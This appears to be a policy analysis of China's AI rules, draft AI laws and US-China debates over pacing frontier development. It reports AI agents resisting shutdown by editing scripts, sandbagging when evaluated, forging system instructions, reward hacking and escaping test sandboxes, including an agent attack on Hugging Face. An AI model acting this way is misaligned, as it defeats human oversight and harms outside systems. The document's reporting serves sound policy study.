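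Wang Hongyu has signalled something similar. He is a division chief in the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, which is part of the legislature's Standing Committee. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) describes his approach as tailored. His post gives his opinion some weight, but he published it in a journal article based on a 2024 speech, not in a draft bill.

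The debate is largely about timing. Several experts interviewed for Procuratorial Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) brought up the Collingridge dilemma: governments can easily change a technology's course early on, when they cannot yet foresee its harms, but by the time the harms are clear, the technology has spread and its course is hard to change. The newspaper cited OpenAI's decision in August to slow the expansion of its models as a reason to write rules earlier. It also reported a preliminary consensus among scholars that China should neither wait for a single comprehensive law nor let the technology develop unchecked.

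Separate rules and the trigger-based regulation in the new five-year plan both suit harms that people can already see. Regulators could write rules for synthetic faces, for example, because these were already causing trouble. A contributor to DigiChina's forum on the plan warns that when the state steps in late, sharp swings in regulation can frighten investors. Late intervention could also fail to stop a model from escaping control.

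The scholars and legislators who want a single law also have good arguments. In 2025 Quan Heng, Party secretary of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and a deputy in the National People's Congress, proposed one with other deputies. According to Geopolitechs, they argued that the existing data and privacy laws each regulate a single element of AI, while local regulations rank too low to govern systems that operate across regions. Zhang Linghan adds that liability and the legal status of AI need consistent treatment. Even Zhi wants to move algorithm filing, transparency duties and safety assessments from ministry rules into higher-ranking law, to give them more authority.

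Cities and provinces are meanwhile experimenting with their own AI rules. *瞭望丨AI立法地方探路* (2026), from the state magazine Outlook, describes local AI laws as exploratory steps toward more forward-looking national safety rules. In Hangzhou, the home of DeepSeek and Alibaba, the planning commission drafted a regulation with a separate chapter on open source. The local newspaper 每日商报 called this a national first in its article *首次将"开源开放"设为独立章节* (2026). The draft would protect those who share open-source data from some liability, but also introduce graded safety assessments for open-source technology. A city that wants AI companies to stay will probably be more generous to them than a national regulator would be, so national legislators should treat its results with some caution.

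### What the scholars' drafts would change

Scholars have written several complete draft laws while the government has been deciding what it wants. The drafts have no legal force, but they show which limits Chinese jurists consider workable.

The strictest licensing proposal came in 2023, when a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Zhi's own institution, published a model law built around a "negative list" of AI products and services too risky to develop or offer without a government permit. Products not on the list would only go through a filing procedure. A government that put frontier models on the list could delay or refuse their development, so this is the closest thing in the Chinese drafts to a legal basis for a slowdown. However, the team left the contents of the list to a new national AI office, which could keep it short if it were under pressure to promote growth.

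A second group, with Zhang Linghan in a leading role, published its own draft in 2024. The draft imposed heavier duties on "critical AI", a category that included foundation models above official thresholds for computing power, number of parameters or scale of use. Regulators would then have a legal reason to examine the largest models because of their size, whatever products use them. Quan's proposal instead sorts AI *applications* into prohibited, high-risk, transparency-risk and low-risk groups, as the European Union's AI Act does, so a model could become far more capable without changing category. Geopolitechs would be "genuinely surprised" if the legislature adopted a European-style framework.

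A draft that scholars at Zhejiang University published in October 2026 responds more to complaints from business. Experts whom Caixin interviewed for *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said the draft protects users' rights while reducing duplicate compliance work, procedures before launch and burdens on small companies. Different people wrote these drafts, so they do not prove that Chinese legal opinion has moved towards lighter rules. But the newest one aims to reduce procedures before launch, whereas the 2023 model law would have required a permit even earlier.

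The Supreme People's Court has acted on AI liability before the legislature. Its opinion of 7 September 2026 was the country's first judicial policy document on AI disputes, according to Qazinform's *China issues first judicial rules for AI-related disputes*. Unless another law provides otherwise, a developer is liable only if it was at fault. Judges are to consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what precautions the developer took or could have taken, and what the user could foresee. The Chinese text, which Mondaq's *中国最高法发布《涉人工智能纠纷案件意见》* reproduces, applies product liability to AI built into physical goods, making the manufacturer liable for defects.

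Some lawyers want the state to go further. Li Shiliang, an NPC deputy who heads the Sichuan lawyers' association, told Procuratorial Daily, the newspaper of China's prosecutors, that tougher pursuit of AI developers and controllers was needed to curb illegal conduct. Pan Jingui, a law professor in Chongqing, told the paper that developers cannot claim to be neutral suppliers of a tool, because they choose the training data, design the model and filter what it produces. The paper has an institutional interest in stronger enforcement. One of its leading examples was a model that produced pictures of soldiers smoking and showing tattoos, which prosecutors in Shanghai considered damaging to the army's image. Firmer liability of this kind could make developers filter outputs more carefully without discouraging them from training larger models.

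By contrast, the government's data agency proposed in November that companies should be able to seek reduced liability or none if they have obeyed the law and taken reasonable precautions, as the Hong Kong news service etnet reported in *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026). This would reward precautions, but liability still does little to slow frontier development, because courts award damages after someone has been harmed and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

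The proposals are most lenient toward research and open-source work. Zhi wants regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out new technology under supervision, and tolerance for honest mistakes. Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University's law school, also wants room for trial and error, provided that minimum safety requirements are met and social protections keep the public's trust. Under the court's opinion, judges should be cautious when dealing with innovative conduct in AI research.

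A later version of the Academy of Social Sciences' model law would exempt from liability anyone who gives away code modules for AI development and openly explains their functions and risks. The court took up a similar idea in September, but said only that judges may grant an appropriate exemption. It also told judges to consider how open and closed models differ in how risks spread and how far anyone can control them. The distinction matters most for powerful open-weight models. A frontier model's complete weights can be as free and honestly documented as a small code library, but the developer cannot take the weights back once they are released.

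## Foreign views on whether China would agree to slow down

The debate abroad is about whether Beijing would stop any AI development because another country had done so, while Chinese advisers argue mostly about which systems the state should be able to stop. President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson believe Beijing would not, and that American restraint would give China the lead. Amodei wants the democracies to slow down while chip controls keep them ahead, and to seek Chinese cooperation from that position. Others, including Brian Tse and Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, think the two countries share enough worries to make real commitments.

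### If America slows, China keeps going

Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a New Indian Express column on Amodei's September essay, quotes him as saying in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins." It also quotes his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". Security analysts have made the same case to Congress. Feith (2026), testifying to the Senate Banking Committee, praised the administration for recognising that "America must win the AI race with China".

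The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises this reasoning but summarises it fairly: whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence wins, because they will use the advantage for strategic gain. If that is right, even a modest chance that China would cheat makes a pacing agreement too risky.

Before he changed his mind, Amodei argued that Beijing wouldn't follow an American slowdown. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if every company in the democracies stopped or slowed, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", because AI was too valuable to them, economically and militarily, and nobody had a meaningful way to enforce a deal. His argument doesn't require Chinese leaders to be reckless, since even a leader who feared losing control of AI could see a rival's pause as the best chance to overtake it.

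People who take AI risk seriously share the worry. According to *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, holding back AI could do more harm than good in two main ways, by concentrating power or by unwisely ceding ground to authoritarian regimes.

All this assumes that China would carry on whatever the United States offered, which nobody has tested. Beijing's September replies answered an American proposal that came with restrictions on China's chips, so they are weak evidence of how it would answer an offer of equal restraint. Trump also has an objection unrelated to China. According to The New Indian Express, he called fear of AI a "hoax". If he believes that, a Chinese signature wouldn't persuade him, because he would see no danger for the agreement to prevent.

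In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to press ahead, American companies would resume development, as slowly as they could without losing the race. The United States would then have lost only part of its lead, provided that Washington could tell in time that the talks had failed.

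Observers disagree about how much that would reduce the American lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, puts the American advantage higher than Amodei does. He particularly doubts that China would push the frontier much further once it had caught up.

Another reply concerns the prize for winning. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In the model, what the countries do depends on four quantities: the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and how uncertain they are that the prize exists. Depending on these, both pause, both race, or the leader pauses while the other country races to overtake it. In another case, both would prefer to pause, but each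 fears that the other will exploit the pause.

In the model, a larger advantage for the winner leaves less room for agreement, and the column points out that Trump and Bessent speak as if that advantage were at its maximum. But the harm from losing control of AI can outweigh the benefit of winning, and a government that believed this would have a reason to stop even while it was ahead. The model can't show whether the belief is true, and Trump clearly doesn't hold it.

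Some critics also look at who promoted the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration and the next day told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War." A commercial motive is a reason to check the claim but doesn't make it false.

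### Slow down, but stay ahead

Amodei now thinks the democracies can slow down without giving China the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. He wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

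He would get that time by holding China back. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as writing that a key part of pacing is to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would restrict chips and chipmaking equipment, act against smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad, and protect better against theft. He also wants to stop unauthorised distillation, in which a developer cheaply trains a model on the outputs of a better one.

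His company had argued for chip controls well before pacing. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic describes computing power as the most important ingredient of frontier models and says the democracies mainly need to avoid squandering their advantage in it.

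Amodei expects negotiation to come in stages. The New Indian Express reports that his September essay sets out four levels of agreement with China, and The Indian Express describes each one. The last column of the table below separates safety measures from limits on pace.

| Level | What both countries would accept | Amodei's assessment | Would it slow frontier development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ban on AI assistance for biological weapons | A place to start | No |
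| 2 | Tests of powerful models before release, covering cyber, biological and alignment risks | A place to start | Not by itself |
| 3 | A speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Just at the edge of the possible | Yes |
| 4 | A full pause | Unlikely, because compliance would be extremely hard to verify | Yes |

He compares the third level to SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their nuclear missiles, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

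His second essay, of 30 November, describes how a speed limit could work inside the United States. Normally a company can use a new model to help build the next one as soon as training ends. A better model shortens the wait for its successor, which can then speed up work on the model after that. Amodei would impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to advance future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains.

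Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to the same article. If only one country observed the limit, it would give up part of that speedup while its rival kept it.

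Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If one waiting period delayed the next American model by its full length, it would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead. The real delay would probably be shorter, because engineers and older models could carry on working. To protect the lead, Amodei combines domestic rules with measures against China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he applauds the new incident channel. Mowshowitz adds that Amodei backs three chip-control bills (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security).

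Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agrees with part of this. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote in September, and he promised to admit outside evaluators as Anthropic had. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Altman did not fully endorse the plan. His reply did not commit him to Amodei's chip controls or proposed stages for negotiating with China. When Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, Altman answered, "But you could win the Nobel Peace Prize, tho," as Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman was joking, but his answer suggests he thinks a president could achieve a deal between governments.

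Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since suggested tracking the pace of progress by its base models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI also released a new frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, while Anthropic was holding back its general releases.

Amodei's plan assumes that China will become easier to bargain with as it falls further behind. He argued that widening the American lead over the next three to five years could give both sides more room to negotiate limits. This is somewhat plausible, since a country with a large lead can wait without losing it, and its rival has little hope of winning by speeding up.

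But Amodei's timelines are hard to reconcile. He fears a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months, but the bargaining position he wants would take years to build. He also wants to gain a year or two from a lead he estimates at a year or less. He could answer that American companies would begin pacing at once and that chip controls would lengthen the lead. Lifland still thinks this falls far short, because making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. The United States would therefore probably need China's agreement much sooner than Amodei plans to get it.

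Chip controls may also make that agreement harder to reach. In the Leuven model, as The New Indian Express reports it, a laggard stops racing when it comes to see catastrophe as more damaging, not when its chip supply falls. The column notes that Amodei gave three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. The Cairo Review also sees the controls, and the zero-sum thinking behind them, as obstacles to a shared safety framework. Xi's complaints about "overstretching the national security concept" give that view some support. Controls could still do what Amodei most needs, which is to limit what China can build regardless of what it wants. That would give the United States time to slow its own development, but it is not a good reason to expect China to slow down too.

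*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* disputes an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that an autocratic China with advanced AI is a threat to other countries. Someone who accepted that objection would have little reason to put American leadership ahead of a joint slowdown.

### Enough common ground to bargain

Supporters of early talks want the two governments to discuss their fears before either has a decisive lead. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged them to use their September dialogue to share concerns about loss of control and to start discussing how to moderate the speed of development. It conceded that such talks between distrustful rivals might look like "a fool's errand" and that nobody should expect a treaty. But it saw signs of an opening and thought it "far more foolish" not to test it.

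There is good evidence that Chinese concerns overlap with Amodei's, including Xi's appeals for human control, the red line that Andrew Yao signed and even Gao Wen's exception for systems that rewrite their own goals. Matt Sheehan also found that Beijing has already accepted product delays for the sake of rules it cared about.

In the Leuven model's case of mutual mistrust, both countries fear the dangers of AI and want to pause, but neither dares to. They would need a way to see what the other was doing more than better arguments about the danger, which they already agree on. An open letter that Fortune (2026) covered in July called for tools, built with international coordination, that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Fortune also noted that some experts want a deal modelled on nuclear arms control.

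This could lead to a pacing agreement only if Chinese leaders take "human control" to include the power to stop a training run. Their public statements don't establish that they do, and even Sheehan, who favours talks on testing, doubts that the two governments will soon agree to mutual restraint. The overlap therefore supports the first two levels of Amodei's table much better than the last two, and only the last two would slow AI development. Supporters can reasonably reply that the two governments are unlikely to agree to cap models before they have tested one together.

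### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how bad a Chinese lead would be, but much of it depends on four questions that evidence can help answer.

- Do Chinese rules reach the development of models, or only the services that companies offer to the public? If regulators already control some training, Beijing could slow it by tightening a familiar procedure. If they control only what users see, a pacing agreement would require a kind of control that China has not yet used.
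- How far does the state direct its AI companies? A promise from Beijing is worth little if private developers such as DeepSeek can ignore it. But a state strong enough to make them stop could also organise a secret project, so a finding of tight control would help both Trump's argument and that of his critics.
- What would a slowdown cost China? The cost would be fairly low if Beijing mainly wants to spread existing AI, and much higher if it needs better models to defend its networks or if an agreement froze it in second place. Amodei's chip controls bear on this too, because a country that can't get the chips for a larger model loses less by promising not to train one.
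- Could each side check that the other was complying? The New Indian Express recalls that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. SALT capped missiles, which satellites can count. A data centre training its own successor looks from outside just like one answering questions about recipes, and Amodei concedes that companies might game limits on the inputs to AI research.

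## What Chinese rules require, and whether they reach model development

China's binding AI rules apply mainly to services that companies offer to the public. Officials can examine how a company trained the model behind such a service, but no rule in force limits how much computing power goes into a model or how capable the model can be. Chinese standards experts have written about models that deceive their testers and escape human control, but nearly all of what they have written is non-binding advice.

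### The binding rules

Chinese regulators wrote their AI rules one technology at a time. The rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in 2022, cover the software that chooses what people see in news feeds, video apps and online shops. They require companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations and to file influential algorithms with the CAC. Rules on deep synthesis, meaning computer-generated voices, faces and similar material, followed in early 2023.

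The Interim Measures on generative AI services took effect that August. According to Mint, they require providers that offer these services to the public to follow rules on training data, personal information, content and security. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

The amended Cybersecurity Law came into force in January 2026, though its article on AI mainly provides a legal basis for later rules. In July, rules took effect on human-like interaction services, such as companion chatbots. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that officials impose limits of this kind because they fear chatbots will make people psychologically dependent, endanger children or set off social unrest.

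None of these rules becomes stricter as models become more capable. A company that trains a new model with ten times the computing power of its old one, and offers it in the same way, has the same duties as before. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis similarly found that the binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require frontier developers to assess risks based on what a model can do.

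### How a company files a service

The filing procedure is where the CAC gets closest to a model. Any company that deploys a generative AI service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" has to file, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. The phrase is broad enough to cover most chatbots open to the public. A company goes through roughly these steps:

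1. It checks its training data. Staff examine a sample, and they must reportedly judge at least 96% of it safe.
2. It compiles a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms, covering 31 categories of risk such as political sensitivity, violence and discrimination.
3. It questions the model, using a bank of 20,000 to 70,000 questions. The model must reportedly refuse at least 95% of the prohibited ones. It must also answer ordinary questions, so a company can't pass by making the model refuse everything.
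4. It writes a safety assessment report of more than 100 pages, which sets out where the training data came from and what security measures the company has taken.
5. The CAC reviews the application. Its officials can examine the training data, the algorithms and the annotation, meaning the labels that workers attach to data.
6. If the CAC is satisfied, it adds the service to a list that it publishes periodically, and the company can launch.

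ChinaTalk counts more than 6,000 filings, including 67 from Alibaba, ten from Huawei and three from DeepSeek. That total includes both algorithms and products, so the number of generative AI services is smaller.

The tests in this procedure mostly check a model's answers. A model can answer one prohibited question in twenty and still meet the 95% pass mark. The CAC can probably tolerate that when the worst result is an embarrassing reply about Tiananmen Square, but it would be a poor standard for questions about making a pathogen. Refusal tests are also little help in judging whether a model can break into a computer network, because an agent could do that while carrying out an ordinary request.

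The CAC also holds every developer to the same standard. ChinaTalk's writer posed as a student start-up that had adapted Alibaba's Qwen model, and found sellers on the shopping site Taobao offering to help with the paperwork. The start-up would have had to meet the same requirements as Alibaba. A regulator worried about frontier capabilities would demand much more from the company that trained the model than from students who adapted it.

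Filing does give a company that plans a public launch good reason to clean its data before training, because bad material is hard to remove from a finished model. This affects the model's knowledge and its answers about politics, but it doesn't stop the company from making the model larger or better at writing software.

Sheehan found that the rules have also delayed launches. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Chinese companies postponed their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished the generative AI measures, though they could continue training.

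### The exemption for research

The scope clause of the 2023 measures exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The exemption covers university experiments as well as frontier models that companies use only internally.

The measures do address training. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao points out that they impose duties on the handling of pre-training data and on annotation, and let regulators inspect training data and algorithms. But a company has those duties only if it provides a service to the public, and it may have finished training its model by the time an official reads its application.

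Zhao compares this with Amodei's proposal to put independent evaluators inside AI companies. Such an evaluator would have an employee's access while a model was still in development and could check whether it had crossed an agreed danger threshold. Under current Chinese rules, no outside evaluator has a continuing role in a laboratory. (Amodei's version is not American law either.)

The exemption matters because AI can be dangerous before the public can use it. Recursive self-improvement happens inside the laboratory, so a pacing agreement that limited it would have to regulate an activity that China's main generative AI rules do not cover.

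### From a hypothetical danger to reported incidents

The official texts that discuss such dangers come mostly from TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance. On 9 September 2024 it released *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, whose introduction says the framework is meant to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative. *The Standard* reports that the committee could not rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, developing self-awareness and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control. Geopolitechs, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, says the first version worked more like a "declaration" of goals and principles.

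Version 2.0, released in September 2025, described a faster route to the same outcome. AI could make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. TC260 also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website later said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern in this version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

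The CAC again guided the work on version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026. TC260 brought together research institutes and companies to write it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The earlier versions treated loss of control mainly as a future possibility, but the Chinese text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that have already resisted human control. Some altered or disabled a shutdown script to continue with a task. Others noticed they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Models trying to raise their test scores also broke out of isolated environments and into real outside systems. TC260 names no company, but the last case closely resembles the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

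The committee also discusses recursive self-improvement in the preface. It writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency, in which models learn, optimise and improve themselves, and that people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) summarises this as a warning that the trend "could exceed human control". The Chinese text is slightly more cautious, because TC260 leaves open whether this will happen.

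TC260 describes three cyber risks. Attackers can now direct complicated operations in plain language. Defences built on fixed rules and known attack patterns may fail. And an agent given a legitimate task may attack another system without being told to, because that helps it finish the task. A filing test built around forbidden questions would probably miss the last risk, since nobody needs to ask the agent for anything prohibited.

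TC260 is much less specific about what anyone must do in response. It calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), in the same paragraph that asks for equal emphasis on development and security. It also calls for studying common guidelines for catastrophic AI risks, and had been calling for such guidelines since at least 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Zhao says that under version 3.0 developers should check safety during training, but that version gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to inspect.

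In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, says that version 3.0 is "not mandatory" but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. A company that wants the CAC's goodwill would therefore be unwise to ignore it. According to the South Korean news site OhmyNews, the framework's advice is supposed to become national standards, then detailed rules for each industry, and finally company practice.

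TC260's framework proposes to grade risks by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is, and then to match safeguards to the grade. OhmyNews reports that there are five grades. Because intelligence is a property of the model itself, a binding standard that adopted this scheme could give China its first requirements that increase with capability. The scheme currently requires nothing, and nobody has announced such a standard.

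In November the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned in even stronger language that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. A Qiushi article can prepare officials for a change of policy, but it doesn't bind developers, and this one didn't call for a slowdown.

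### Rules for agents

China has moved faster on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps. In May 2026 the CAC, the planning ministry and the industry ministry issued a joint policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. According to The Standard, developers are to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They should also guard against poisoned data and manipulated algorithms. Users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and keep the final say.

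Sun (2026), in *Ctrl+AI+Reg*, and Mint's *How is China guarding its AI models?* both call the document guidelines, which seems more accurate than Reuters's description of its provisions as "rules" that "require" action from developers. The document directs officials and sets out what the ministries expect of companies, but the CAC probably could not use it by itself to fine a developer.

That may change, because China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. In July, TC260 published a practice guide on deploying and using agents securely, and on 18 September it opened for comment a second guide on how to develop them.

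| Document | Legal force | Who should follow it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Advice | Developers, service providers, users and regulators |
| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | Directs officials; probably guidance for companies | Ministries and agent developers |
| Practice guide on using agents (July 2026) | Advice | Organisations that deploy or use agents |
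| Practice guide on developing agents (draft, September 2026) | Advice, even when final | Agent developers |
| National standard on agent safety (in drafting) | Mandatory once in force | Probably agent developers and providers |
| Cybersecurity incident reporting measures (2025) | Binding | Organisations that run networks in China |

The incident reporting measures in the last row contain little about AI, but they may be the rule most likely to apply when an AI agent does serious damage. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that organisations must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but need not inform the public. Beijing could therefore learn of a Chinese equivalent of the Hugging Face attack while foreign governments and the victims' customers heard nothing.

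### One model from training to agent

A Chinese company that wants to train a model more capable than any that exists does not have to ask the CAC for a licence or report how much computing power it plans to use. China's data and privacy laws apply to the material it collects. The project may also need an ethics review under trial measures that the science ministry and other bodies issued in 2023. These require research organisations to review some sensitive projects before they start, and call for outside experts to check work on certain kinds of AI, such as models able to mobilise public opinion. An ethics committee could refuse a project, but it usually belongs to the organisation proposing the research. The measures contain no threshold for computing power or dangerous capabilities.

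TC260 advises the company to test the model's safety throughout training. The company must report to the authorities if the model escapes its test environment and seriously damages another organisation's systems, but it doesn't have to report a result that only shows the model could do so.

Then its engineers start using the model to write code and run experiments for its successor. The generative AI measures don't require a filing for this, because the public has no access. This stage is realistic, since Chinese developers openly want to automate their own research. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* reports that researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other institutions set out five stages of recursive self-improvement three days after TC260 published version 3.0. In the last stage, an AI system keeps improving its own methods of improvement.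 The researchers wanted strict safeguards, including verified test environments, but gave no timetable. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, said the same week that it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds from a US$5 billion fundraising round on its next models and a "fully self-training system".

The binding duties mostly begin when the company opens a chatbot to the public. It must file the service, and filing includes the checks on training data and answers. After launch it must manage content, protect users and label what the model produces. If it offers the model as a virtual friend, the rules on human-like interaction also apply. The CAC has real power at this stage because it can keep the service off the Chinese market.

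The company might also publish the model's weights. Zhao says that release alone may not clearly count as providing a service to the public, so the duty to file might not arise. Anyone who later used the weights to run a public chatbot in China would have to file that chatbot, but a criminal running a copy at home would be unlikely to file. TC260 writes in version 3.0 that people can remove or weaken the safeguards of open models and that no developer can repair every copy. The company could therefore face fewer binding duties for releasing the weights, which it cannot reverse, than for running a chatbot that it could quickly shut down.

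Finally, the company turns the model into an agent that books travel and handles payments. A public version needs a filing, and the May policy applies, so the company should be able to interrupt the agent and users should keep the final decision. According to OhmyNews, the framework's appendix on agents says that each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, people should approve high-risk operations, and the operator should withdraw an agent's credentials when retiring it. The mandatory standard could make some of this binding.

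### What Chinese developers test

Chinese developers publish little about dangerous capabilities. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine of those had a result published by launch. The Indian Express reported that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

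These figures cover only what the companies published, and they may have tested more. SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American developers, and its count goes back to 2021, so it includes many models that were never near the frontier. The absence of any published test across all three kinds of danger is more informative than the 3.6%, because it applies even to the most capable recent models.

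DeepSeek shows how hard it is to judge a company's safety practices from outside. According to Mint, the company says that throughout development it runs safety assessments and red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. But Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that the system card for version 3.2, released in December 2025, mentioned no safety evaluations before deployment. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral, so weak safety practice is not limited to China.

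Chinese companies have been more open about how their agents behave in training. Colville reviewed their 2026 technical papers and found that all the companies were struggling with reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task as intended. A DeepSeek model tried to forge official system instructions, brought down internal systems and reached the code-sharing site GitHub although the company had blocked other routes. Moonshot reported that its Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems in early testing. None of the papers disclosed an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or harming an outside organisation.

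Reuters reported that Kimi K3 had bypassed a testing sandbox of Britain's AI Security Institute in August. Colville describes a test that month by the American start-up Frontier Security, in which a misconfigured sandbox let the model reach selected websites, and it went straight to GitHub. These are probably the same test. If so, the model used access it had been given by mistake, which is good evidence that it was inclined to cheat but weak evidence that it could defeat a secure sandbox.

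According to The Korea Times, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has suggested that Chinese AI may not yet be advanced enough to pose the risks that worry American companies, and that developers may need to speed up before they "also feel the risks". The technical papers show that Chinese models already engage in the same kind of cheating that led OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face, which partly contradicts him. He may still be right that the most severe dangers would only come with greater capability, but in that case it would be sensible to build the tests before more capable models arrive.

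Some of that work has started. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 and a new round of evaluations in 2026. It works with an industry alliance to recruit companies, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Concordia AI released a second version of its platform for monitoring frontier risks in July. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China* (2026), reported that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

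China also has a body that it presents as its counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that in mid-2025 this body mainly represented China abroad and did not appear set up to test frontier models independently.

Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, which helped write version 3.0, has acknowledged part of the gap. He said that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Another contributor described a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. That would be a reasonable design for frontier models if testing began before release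 and covered models kept for internal use.

### Can any rule stop a training run?

No Chinese rule in force lets a regulator stop a training run because the resulting model might be too capable. Officials could sometimes stop one for another reason, for example by ordering a company to stop processing illegally collected personal data that the run depends on. An ethics committee could also turn down a project. But a company that used lawful data and satisfied its committee could train a model of any size.

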